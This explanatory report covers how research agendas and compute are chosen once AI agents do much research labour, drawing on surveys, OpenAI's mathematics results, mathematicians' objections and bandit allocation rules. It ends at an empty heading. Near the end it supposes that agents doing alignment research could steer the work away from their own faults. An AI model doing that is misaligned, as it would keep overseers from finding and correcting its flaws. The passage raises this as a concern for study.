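# Choosing research directions when AI systems do most of the research labour

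## What changes when research labour becomes cheap

For most of the history of science, the main limit on research has been trained people's time. A doctoral student spends years on a handful of questions, a laboratory hires as many researchers as its grants will pay for, and many ideas go untested because nobody has time to try them. AI companies now build *research agents*, AI systems that carry out research steps by themselves, such as reading papers, proposing experiments, writing code, running tests and writing up the results. At the end of 2026, these agents do a good deal of the daily labour in some fields, especially research on AI.

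The other inputs to research have not become cheap at the same rate. An experiment still uses computing power or laboratory time, and somebody still has to check the result. Somebody also has to decide which of very many possible projects should get resources and checking. This is an old problem in the management of science, but cheap research labour changes the conditions under which people make that decision.

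### The stages of a research project

A project has roughly five stages: choosing a question, proposing a method, running it, checking the result and deciding what the result means. Suppose a team asks whether chatbots flatter people more after training on user ratings. It proposes training two copies of a model, one with ratings and one without, and comparing them on 500 conversations. It trains and scores the models, looks for bugs and rival explanations, and decides whether the finding should change how the company trains its products. Real projects often return to earlier stages, but the division is useful because AI agents have improved more at some stages than at others.

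AI systems are strongest in the middle of the research process, between choosing a direction and judging the results. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Citing a second instalment from November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They do well at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

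It is easier to measure how much work AI agents do than what they achieve. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, but Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures running time, not whether the experiments worked.

Scientists elsewhere also hand AI the middle stages of research first. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) classified 207,049 research sessions with the company's model Claude and its coding agent Claude Code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions. Generating ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% and 2.1%, although it takes an estimated 7.1% of researchers' time and 528 surveyed scientists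 ranked it most important for their results. Some of that gap may come from the classification, since a scientist can have an idea during a session about data. Anthropic also suggested that some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves.

AI already influences which questions scientists consider, though people mostly make the choice. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a free ChatGPT plan. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the model what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) that scientists brought a specific question in about 35% of messages about ideas, asked for improvements to an existing idea in 36%,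 and asked the model to propose the question in 23%.

Some of the best-known discoveries made with AI also depended on people's judgement. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind agent that generates programs, keeps the ones that score best, and creates new ones from them. It found a way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* noted that people had chosen the problem, written the program that scored the answers, and decided that the result mattered.

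Computers can check some results, such as mathematical proofs written in a formal language, but people do much of the other checking. Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the scientists in their study, and 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reported that about 45% of them said time spent checking or correcting answers limits the model's value to them.

### Directions, agendas and budgets

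A *research direction* is a line of inquiry broad enough to hold many projects. For example, finding out what the internal parts of a neural network compute is a direction, and a study of one part of one network is a project within it. A *research agenda* is the set of directions that an organisation or field pursues, with the share of resources each receives. A laboratory that spends 60% of its budget on studying network internals and 40% on testing model honesty has a different agenda from one that reverses the shares.

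*Experiment compute* is computing power used for research, such as training fifty small test models, rather than for serving customers, such as answering the public's questions. *Exploration* means trying uncertain directions to learn how valuable they are, and *exploitation* means putting more into directions already known to be valuable. For example, a team might explore by giving ten untested ideas a week of compute each, then exploit by giving the next three months to the idea that did best.

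A *proxy measure* is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that cannot be scored. For example, the share of trick questions that a model answers truthfully is a proxy for its honesty. Proxies matter when choosing research directions because an agent can run unattended for as long as it has a score to improve. AlphaEvolve, for example, cannot start without a score.

### A laboratory with labour at a hundredth of the price

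Take an invented laboratory with ten researchers, a fixed cluster of chips and one senior scientist who checks results. Each project takes one researcher a year. The cluster has room for 40 projects a year. The senior scientist needs two weeks to check a project properly and so gets through 25 in a working year of fifty weeks. A project counts only if it gets labour, compute and a check, so the yearly output is the smallest of the three capacities:

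output = min(labour, compute, reviewing)

Now let the cost of labour fall a hundredfold, with the wage bill unchanged.

| Projects a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour allows | 10 | 1,000 |
| Experiment compute allows | 40 | 40 |
| Reviewing allows | 25 | 25 |
| Finished and checked | 10 | 25 |

Output rises two and a half times, to 25 results a year. A further hundredfold fall in the cost of labour would add nothing, but a second reviewer would raise output to 40. If the laboratory runs its cluster at full capacity with only one reviewer, 15 unchecked results accumulate each year.

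Cheap research labour increases the value of choosing well more than it increases the amount of research done. Suppose one idea in twenty is worth 10 units and the rest are worth 1, for an average of 1.45. Before the change, a laboratory has 20 ideas a year and time for 10. Picking blindly yields 14.5 units on average, while picking perfectly yields one excellent idea and nine ordinary ones, worth 19 units, or about a third more. After the change, the laboratory has 1,000 ideas, 50 of them excellent, and can pursue 25. Picking blindly now yields about 36 units on average, while picking perfectly yields 250, almost seven times as much.

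Nobody picks perfectly, and researchers have only begun to test how close AI systems come. The calculation also depends on the questionable assumption that the extra ideas are as good as the old ones. If all 980 extra ideas are ordinary, the pool holds only one excellent idea, and blind picking gives about 25 units while perfect picking gives 34. Perfect picking then yields about a third more than blind picking, as it did at the start. How much more important choosing well becomes therefore depends on whether agents supply many good ideas or just many ordinary ones.

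When AI systems do most of the research labour, the choice of project matters less in fields where each trial needs little compute and a machine can check the answer. A bad choice there wastes a day of computing instead of a year of somebody's work, so it is sensible to try everything. This policy fails where a trial ties up a large share of the cluster or two weeks of an expert's attention, because the laboratory still has to ration those however much AI labour it has.

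A better objection is that compute and reviewing will not stay fixed, since agents can do some of the reviewing and design experiments that use fewer chips. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also concerns tasks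 with clear answers, where the need for checking should limit progress least. A doubling fits the invented laboratory reasonably well, since its output also rose by a small multiple.

AI agents run on chips, so their labour can compete with experiments for the same hardware. Even at a hundredth of the price, labour is expensive if a researcher uses enough of it. The heaviest users Udinmwen described spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

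Anthropic's economists developed scenarios for how much AI could raise research output in statistics and computer science. According to a Korean summary of their study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output about doubles with what AI can do now, and rises at most 15 or 16 times if AI takes over every step that is not physical. The economists present these as scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. Any step that can't be automated limits the total gain. If a step takes a sixteenth of the total time and nothing speeds it up, output per unit of time can rise at most sixteenfold, however fast the other steps become.

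### What working scientists report

The best survey evidence so far comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combines about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models (for protein structures or weather, for example), and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The study maps all three onto one list of scientific tasks to compare what scientists use AI for with what they report about it.

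Nearly half of the surveyed scientists use AI every day. Those who reported a net saving of time put it at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Many retellings omit that the average covers only this group. Most of the saved time goes back into research, but some goes into checking AI outputs. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quoted Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three quarters a week for someone who saves seven hours.

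About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall reported that about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The bottleneck argument predicts this pattern, but most of the scientists did not report a growing backlog.

Hall noted that the survey may have reached too many keen users of AI because the team recruited through online panels. The hours are also the scientists' own estimates. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, commenting on similar self-reports in the ChatGPT study, told journalists that people are poor judges of their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse.

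A more serious gap is that the survey did not measure how good the waiting hypotheses are. Codreanu acknowledged this to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, but said that many of them seem worth considering. It is therefore unknown whether the growing queue resembles the pool with 50 excellent ideas or the pool with one. Codreanu expects AI to help sort the queue, perhaps by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but thinks the hard part is deciding how to trade these off. An expensive and uncertain hypothesis may be worth far more than one that is easy to test. There is already some sign that researchers favour the safer option. About half of respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most said that it had broadened research agendas and raised ambitions.

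### Validation as the slow step

Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, had made the same argument two months earlier in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers. The essay divides the work into ideation, finding the best candidate solution, and validation, which means testing whether an idea holds up in reality. Its title refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by conjecture and refutation. The essay argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap, while refutation remains slow and costly because it is still physical and institutional.

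José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team took most of a decade to work out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an agent that has many subagents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the first was the one the team had reached but not yet published. That is impressive, but only the team's earlier laboratory work showed that the first explanation was right. A group starting from the five explanations would still have had to test them.

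In a second case, Gary Peltz at Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates based on long experience and a reading of the literature, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show whether Peltz or Co-Scientist chooses better, and researchers needed cell assays to tell the good picks from the bad ones.

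The essay treats mathematics and computer science as the main exceptions because validation there can run inside a computer. An agent can write a proof in Lean, a formal language, and a program can verify every step. But Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's work on the proof-writing agent Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than people can review them. Verifying a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Validation is harder to speed up in biology and chemistry. Automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and cell lines need time to grow regardless of who planned the experiment.

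DeepMind treats both sides of this argument fairly, but it has a stake in it because it builds both the agents and an automated laboratory, and the essay asks governments to pay for more of both. The survey is only partly independent support for the diagnosis, because Google employees led it too. However, the ChatGPT study, which used a competitor's data, found scientists complaining about the same burden of checking.

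AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run on computers, so agents can in principle go from idea to result without waiting for slow biological processes. But the experiments still need compute, and the largest training runs need a great deal of it. There is also no program that verifies many of the most important results, such as whether a model can be trusted.

When there are more conjectures than anyone can test, the practical questions are about how to choose between them. Who makes that choice inside an AI company or a funding body, and how much of it have they already handed to agents? How should a laboratory divide a fixed compute budget between directions that have produced results and directions that nobody has tried? Can AI systems tell a worthwhile project from a merely plausible one, and would a thousand copies of the same model pick different projects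 or keep returning to the same few? Human scientists have long faced versions of these problems. They choose problems partly out of habit, they favour what is easy to measure, and their funders and employers reward particular directions. Some of that experience should carry over to agents, and some may not.

These questions are most pressing in *alignment research*, the work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Some alignment problems have a score that an agent can raise overnight, while others depend on human judgement, which is slow and sometimes wrong. If laboratories delegate the research to cheap agents, the problems that need human judgement may get less effort than their importance warrants.

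## Who decides what AI systems research

What a research agent works on can depend on who owns the computing power, who chooses the question, who writes the score (the test of whether an attempt has succeeded), and who later decides which results count by publishing them, building on them or funding more of the same. A mathematician working with pen and paper controls the first three alone and leaves the fourth to colleagues. When agents do the work, different organisations often hold these four kinds of control, and each can overrule the others in some way.

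### Four kinds of control over an agenda

AI companies control most of the compute that runs the strongest research agents. Universities and governments largely depend on what the companies sell or give them. Under the Genesis Mission, a programme of the US Department of Energy, OpenAI has promised $4 million of access to its coding agent Codex for about 2,000 researchers, or about $2,000 each. By comparison, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI put the cost of solving one mathematical problem in the "millions of dollars". Whoever controls the compute can overrule everyone else by declining to run a project or by moving its agents to another halfway through.

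People still choose most of the questions that AI systems research. Company staff set the priorities for internal agents, and academic scientists usually bring their own questions or ideas to ChatGPT. Someone who poses a question well can influence how compute is used without owning any. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and in 2026 OpenAI set its agents to work on all those still unsolved.

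Whoever designs the score also has control over the research, though it is less visible. Agents work towards whatever the score rewards, even if the person who chose the question wanted something else. In mathematics, the score often comes from a proof checker such as Lean, which confirms that a proof establishes a statement exactly as written, so whoever writes the formal statement decides what counts as a solution.

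In academic science, journals, prize committees, hiring committees and grant-makers decide which results count, each with its own incentives. Inside a company, managers and customers decide. These decisions influence research slowly because they come after the compute has been used, but a field can still ignore a result, and an idea that nobody studies has little effect. A company can ignore the field's judgement if the result impresses investors or the press.

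AI agents own no compute and mostly choose the steps for answering questions that people give them. They also have some influence over larger choices about what to research, for example in mathematics.

### How OpenAI chose its mathematical targets

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allowed a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that they do.

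The announcement describes in unusual detail how the company picked the problem. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They decided to test a new internal model, in training for only four days, on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Different groups of agents got different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

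Staff also assigned some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of that problem in about 50 hours. The result surprised the staff, who moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass useful insights between groups. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had the proof. Of the 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) that agents wrote across all the problems, they wrote about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

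People at OpenAI controlled the machines, picked the question and decided when to drop the alternatives. The agents influenced the agenda by succeeding, since their Euler result led people to reallocate the compute. The criterion for success came from outside the company, from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Its official formulation lists four statements, any of which settles the problem, and the agents proved one in which a smooth external force acts on the fluid. If the institute had ruled out such forces in 2000, the same proof would not have counted.

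The rumour turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. Axios reported that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it had learned about from their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, a rumour led it to put thousands of agents on neighbouring problems within days, so a small team can now lose its lead on a promising direction as soon as others hear about it.

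By October OpenAI hardly had to choose between problems. On 6 October it released hundreds of manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to the model and got results on 372, or 9%. Of these, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of computing on the ChatGPT Pro plan, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000 by the paper's estimate. If the failed attempts cost about the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost $400,000 to $4 million.

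At those prices, the main choice is which problems to list, and AI systems already have some say in it. Ninety of the results answer questions from a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and AI systems judged which problems belonged on that list.

### The mathematicians' objection

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration objecting to AI companies using major open problems as a benchmark. The declaration accepts that AI models can solve such problems. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

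Its argument starts from the claim that mathematicians want understanding, and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of new understanding because the solution almost always came with new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until they could go into a textbook. Students also learned their craft on problems that their supervisors had picked to build particular skills. An AI system can now supply the answer without any of this, so a solved problem is no longer good evidence that anyone understands more. The signatories fear that a flood of true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground". They add that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work, and that AI-conceived ideas will become part of mathematics only if mathematicians are willing to develop them.

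That last point is a claim to the fourth kind of control. The companies have the machines, choose the targets and can check the proofs, but they can't make a field absorb what they produce. The declaration describes a plausible way for a good proxy to become unreliable. Its weakness is that it doesn't measure any harm, though it could hardly have done so in September, when the largest results were days old.

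The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. The broader *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had come out in June. According to The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, it warned that AI threatens the autonomy of mathematical research, the integrity of proof and the crediting of authors. Attitudes hardened over the summer. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* noted that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months before signing the later declaration.

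More specific demands came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine researchers hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. Martin Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members take no money and have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly. Hairer signed the Fields medallists' declaration, while another member, Timothy Gowers, declined to.

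AGMAI issued *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) after receiving over 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. Its first request was that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If companies continue, AGMAI asks them to publish the prompts, time taken and estimated cost for each result, explain how they chose the problems, and report how many of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. Without the number of failures, outsiders can't tell whether a model is strong or solved a few problems only because it attempted many. AGMAI has no power to enforce these requests.

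### OpenAI's response and its critics

OpenAI did not grant the first request. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, the company argued that it has to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for scientists. Landymore's *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* (2026) reports that later that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the disruption to mathematics but said the work must continue.

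The company followed some of the other advice. It disclosed how many problems it had attempted, promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding AI results, and released complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. But it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten. *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, gives the total as 719 manuscripts.

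A second statement, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (26 October), announced discoveries in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory, including results on the Kakeya conjecture, and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". To turn these data into understanding, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study each result. The experts recommended three different release strategies, and OpenAI adopted this arrangement as an experiment.

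The phrase "raw research data" is a large concession to the Fields medallists, who had argued that a proof alone is not yet understanding. The shepherds also have real influence over how results reach their fields, but they came in after the agents had finished, so they did not change who chose the problems. OpenAI also picked the experts itself, although AGMAI had asked that AI companies not direct how human understanding develops. The critics were not satisfied, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) complained on 5 November that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems two months after its first advances.

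### The case for the companies' choice

The economist Joshua Gans pointed out in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that mathematicians had drawn up the list of targets themselves, deciding that seven problems deserved more attention and putting a million dollars on each. Objecting to the winner is a little awkward after the prize has been advertised for 26 years. The signatories can answer that the prize rested on the old link between solutions and insight, which AI has weakened. That may well be right, but then their complaint is as much about how mathematicians chose to measure progress as about how companies used that measure.

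In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) disputes the premise about what mathematicians want. He describes a spectrum of temperaments, in which some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, and others, himself included, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He thinks both attitudes are legitimate and did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues that theirs was wrong, though he agrees that the field is in crisis. If he is right about the spectrum, no single body can speak for what mathematicians want from AI companies, and the companies' choice suits some mathematicians better than others.

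Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and runs to thousands of pages, is already more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI proof may likewise take a whole community. The comparison holds for length but less well for speed, because the roughly 100 mathematicians who wrote the classification proof understood their own parts as they went.

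AI companies also have their own reasons for working on mathematics. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* observed that the industry treats theorem-proving as a step towards general reasoning. Open problems suit a company that wants to measure its model, because the model cannot have memorised the answers and a computer can check the proofs. These reasons have nothing to do with which theorems mathematics most needs.

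Some of the disagreement is about facts that will become clearer with time. If mathematicians draw useful ideas from the AI proofs, the landmark theory still holds in a new form. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that an AI's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points had already inspired further work. This evidence is relevant but weak, because it is a single example from an interested party.

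### How AI companies divide their compute

Outsiders can see which mathematics problems AI companies picked, but they know much less about how these companies divide compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

The best-known commitment, which has since ended, came from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then scale it up. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. This fixed the amount of compute rather than the share, so if the company's compute grew tenfold, the pledge would equal 2% of the new total.

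Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the 20% of compute it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had publicly chosen the research question and promised the resources, but whoever allocated the chips from week to week could override that promise.

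Estimates of total research compute do not separate out safety research. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving customers. Most of the research share went to experiments and to training other models, and only a minority went to the final training runs of released models. Research managers therefore had a large pool of experiment compute to allocate. The estimate is two years old, and spending has grown a lot since.

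No AI company appears to have published what share of its 2026 research compute goes to safety. The closest disclosures cover either single projects, such as the token counts for Navier–Stokes, or research as a whole, such as OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human ones, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether alignment research gets 2% or 20% of the compute.

A company that published the percentage of its compute used for safety research would also need to define what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell, so a company could count that work under either heading. A useful disclosure would list the main projects and the compute each received, so that outsiders could decide for themselves which ones count as safety. It would also have to include the compute that runs the research agents, because a company could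 give its safety staff many chips for experiments but few agents to design and run them.

### Keeping people in charge of the agenda

Proposals for keeping people in charge would redistribute different kinds of control, and one concerns compute. According to Capucci (2026), one of AGMAI's points is that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models. This would let far more people choose questions, and it would make the rumour problem less one-sided, since Buckmaster could have sent agents of his own. It is also the most expensive proposal, and even with equal access to a model, a department with $2,000 per researcher could not run 10,000 agents at once.

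Other proposals would leave the AI systems where they are but make the choice of research questions more open. AGMAI asks companies to explain how they chose their problems, a request that is easy to meet and that OpenAI has met in part. The group also wants funding for human understanding to go through existing nonprofit institutions, so that neither the companies nor AGMAI itself decides which efforts to support.

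In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes giving original "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. This addresses the medallists' central complaint because it replaces the proxy that AI has weakened. Mathematicians could do it without any company's permission. But no program can check whether an explanation is compelling, so the proposal needs more expert attention, which is already scarce.

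Many people in the field think humans should keep setting research goals for now. In a March conversation, Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, noted that frontier research still depends on human judgement and careful goal-setting, according to OpenAI's summary. The Navier–Stokes episode six months later is consistent with this, since people set the goal there too. Anthropic (2026) argued in a February research round-up that evaluators will need to start testing how well AI systems come up with questions, rather than how well they answer them.

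There is also a reasonable case for letting agents choose their own directions. People did not choose especially carefully in September, when OpenAI's staff followed a rumour to a list of famous problems and then used the agents' work on an easier problem to decide where to concentrate. Agents may also be the only ones who can follow what happens inside a large project. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, which would take one person almost four working years to read at ten seconds each. Where a trial costs a few hundred dollars and a program checks the answer, a bad choice by an agent does little damage.

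The case for letting agents choose research directions is strongest within a single question and weakens as the choice gets broader. An agent comparing two routes to a proof can test which one works. But an agent deciding whether a field needs another proof, or a better explanation of an old one, has no such test unless somebody supplies one, and whoever does so then has much of the control that the agent seemed to have. In alignment research, agents may also have the faults that the research is meant to find, and could steer the research away from them. Researchers have started to compare human-chosen with agent-chosen directions on a scored alignment problem, but agents need the least help choosing directions when the problem is scored.

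## How to divide a compute budget across directions

A laboratory that controls its own compute and knows roughly what each direction would return can find the best split with a short calculation. Usually it does not know the returns, so it has to use some of the compute to estimate them. The mathematics for both cases is decades old, and developers have recently started building versions of it into research agents.

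### Known returns

Take a laboratory with C units of experiment compute and three directions. It gives cᵢ units to direction i and wants to make this total as large as possible:

total value = v₁ ln(1 + c₁/k₁) + v₂ ln(1 + c₂/k₂) + v₃ ln(1 + c₃/k₃), where c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = C

Here vᵢ is how much the laboratory values progress in direction i, kᵢ sets how much compute the direction can absorb before its returns fall off, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes returns diminish. When kᵢ is 10, the first 10 units of compute produce a value of 0.69vᵢ. Adding the same value again takes another 20 units, and adding it a third time takes another 40.

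One more unit of compute in direction i adds about vᵢ/(kᵢ + cᵢ). If this figure is higher in one direction than in another, moving compute to the first raises the total. The laboratory can keep making such moves until the figure is equal in every direction it funds. Economists call this the rule of equal marginal returns and write the common figure as λ (lambda). Setting vᵢ/(kᵢ + cᵢ) equal to λ and solving for cᵢ gives:

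cᵢ = vᵢ/λ − kᵢ, or zero if this is negative

λ is the value of the last unit of compute, and the laboratory finds it by adjusting λ until the allocations add up to C. A direction gets nothing if even its first unit, which adds vᵢ/kᵢ, is worth less than λ.

Suppose the three directions have values of 3, 2 and 1, and every k is 10.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
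| Budget of 100 | 55 | 33 | 12 |
| Budget of 100, with direction 3 recorded as worth zero | 62 | 38 | 0 |

With a budget of 10, λ is 1/6. The first unit spent on direction 3 would add only 1/10, so direction 3 gets nothing until the budget passes 30. With a budget of 100, λ falls to about 1/22 and direction 3 gets 12 units. A larger budget therefore justifies more directions, and the shares move towards 3:2:1 as the budget grows. A small group working on two directions may be dividing its compute as well as a large group working on ten.

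This division assumes that returns rise smoothly with compute. If direction 3 needed a 50-unit training run before it produced anything, its 12 units would be wasted, and the laboratory should give it either at least 50 units or none.

The last row of the table shows what happens if nobody can measure progress in direction 3 and the laboratory's planners record its value as zero. If its true value is still 1, total value falls by only about 3%, from 9.32 to 9.06. The laboratory's records would show an improvement, however, because the measured value of the other two directions rises from 8.55 to 9.06. If direction 3 is worth 3, as much as direction 1, the same split loses almost a quarter of the achievable value, and the records look the same. The mistake also tends to persist, because a direction with no compute produces no results that could correct its recorded value.

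### Rules for unknown returns

Statisticians study the choice between uncertain options as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must choose which to play next. With each play, the gambler gets a payout and learns a little about that machine. For a laboratory, each machine is a research direction and each play is a project. Four of the five rules below come from work on bandits. The economist Martin Weitzman devised the other for a related problem in which trying an option costs money.

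| Rule | What it takes in | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gittins index | A probability model of each direction's future results, and a discount rate | Finds the guaranteed payment that would be as good as each direction, and works on the direction with the highest |
| Upper-confidence rule | Each direction's average result and number of trials | Adds a bonus for having few trials, and picks the highest total |
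| Thompson sampling | A starting belief about each direction, updated with results | Draws a plausible value at random for each direction, and picks the highest draw |
| Weitzman's rule | Each direction's cost and range of possible rewards | Ranks directions by a cutoff value, and stops when a result in hand beats every remaining cutoff |
| Successive halving | A score that can compare directions after equal spending | Gives every direction a small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for the rest, and repeats |

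*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the principle behind the first rule as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. A direction's index depends only on that direction, so a laboratory with 1,000 directions can calculate 1,000 separate numbers instead of planning for every possible sequence of projects. In the classic bandit problem, the rule is optimal if the directions are independent, the laboratory works on one at a time, and the others don't change in the meantime. Few laboratories meet these conditions. The rule also needs a probability model of each direction's future results, which is hard to write down for a direction that nobody has tried.

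Upper-confidence rules need much less information. A common version adds a bonus of √(2 ln t/n) to a direction's average result, where t is the total number of trials so far and n is the number in that direction. Suppose six of ten trials in direction A have succeeded, and the only trial in direction B has failed. A scores 0.6 + 0.69 = 1.29, while B scores 0 + 2.19 = 2.19, so the laboratory tries B again. The rule is sensible when a trial costs a few dollars and the laboratory will run thousands, as it might when comparing recipes for training data on very small models. It is less attractive when the laboratory can run only a dozen trials, because the bonus then affects the scores more than the average results do.

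Thompson sampling suits a laboratory with many agents working in parallel. For each agent, it draws a random success rate for every direction from the laboratory's current estimates, then assigns the agent to the direction with the highest draw. Suppose direction A has succeeded in six of ten trials, nobody has tried direction B, and the laboratory treated all success rates as equally likely before any trials. B's draw beats A's about 42% of the time, so about 42% of the agents go to B. If B then fails three times in a row, its share drops to about 5%. A simple upper-confidence rule would send every agent to the same direction until the first results came back.

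Successive halving needs no probabilities. With 16 directions and 64 units of compute, a laboratory can give 1 unit to each direction, then 2 more to each of the best eight, 4 more to each of the best four, and 8 more to each of the best two. Each round uses 16 units, and the last two directions end up with 15 units each instead of the 4 they would get from an even split. Of the five rules, this one seems the easiest to use on a long list of comparable projects that need little compute, but it drops directions that start slowly.

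### A worked example of Weitzman's rule

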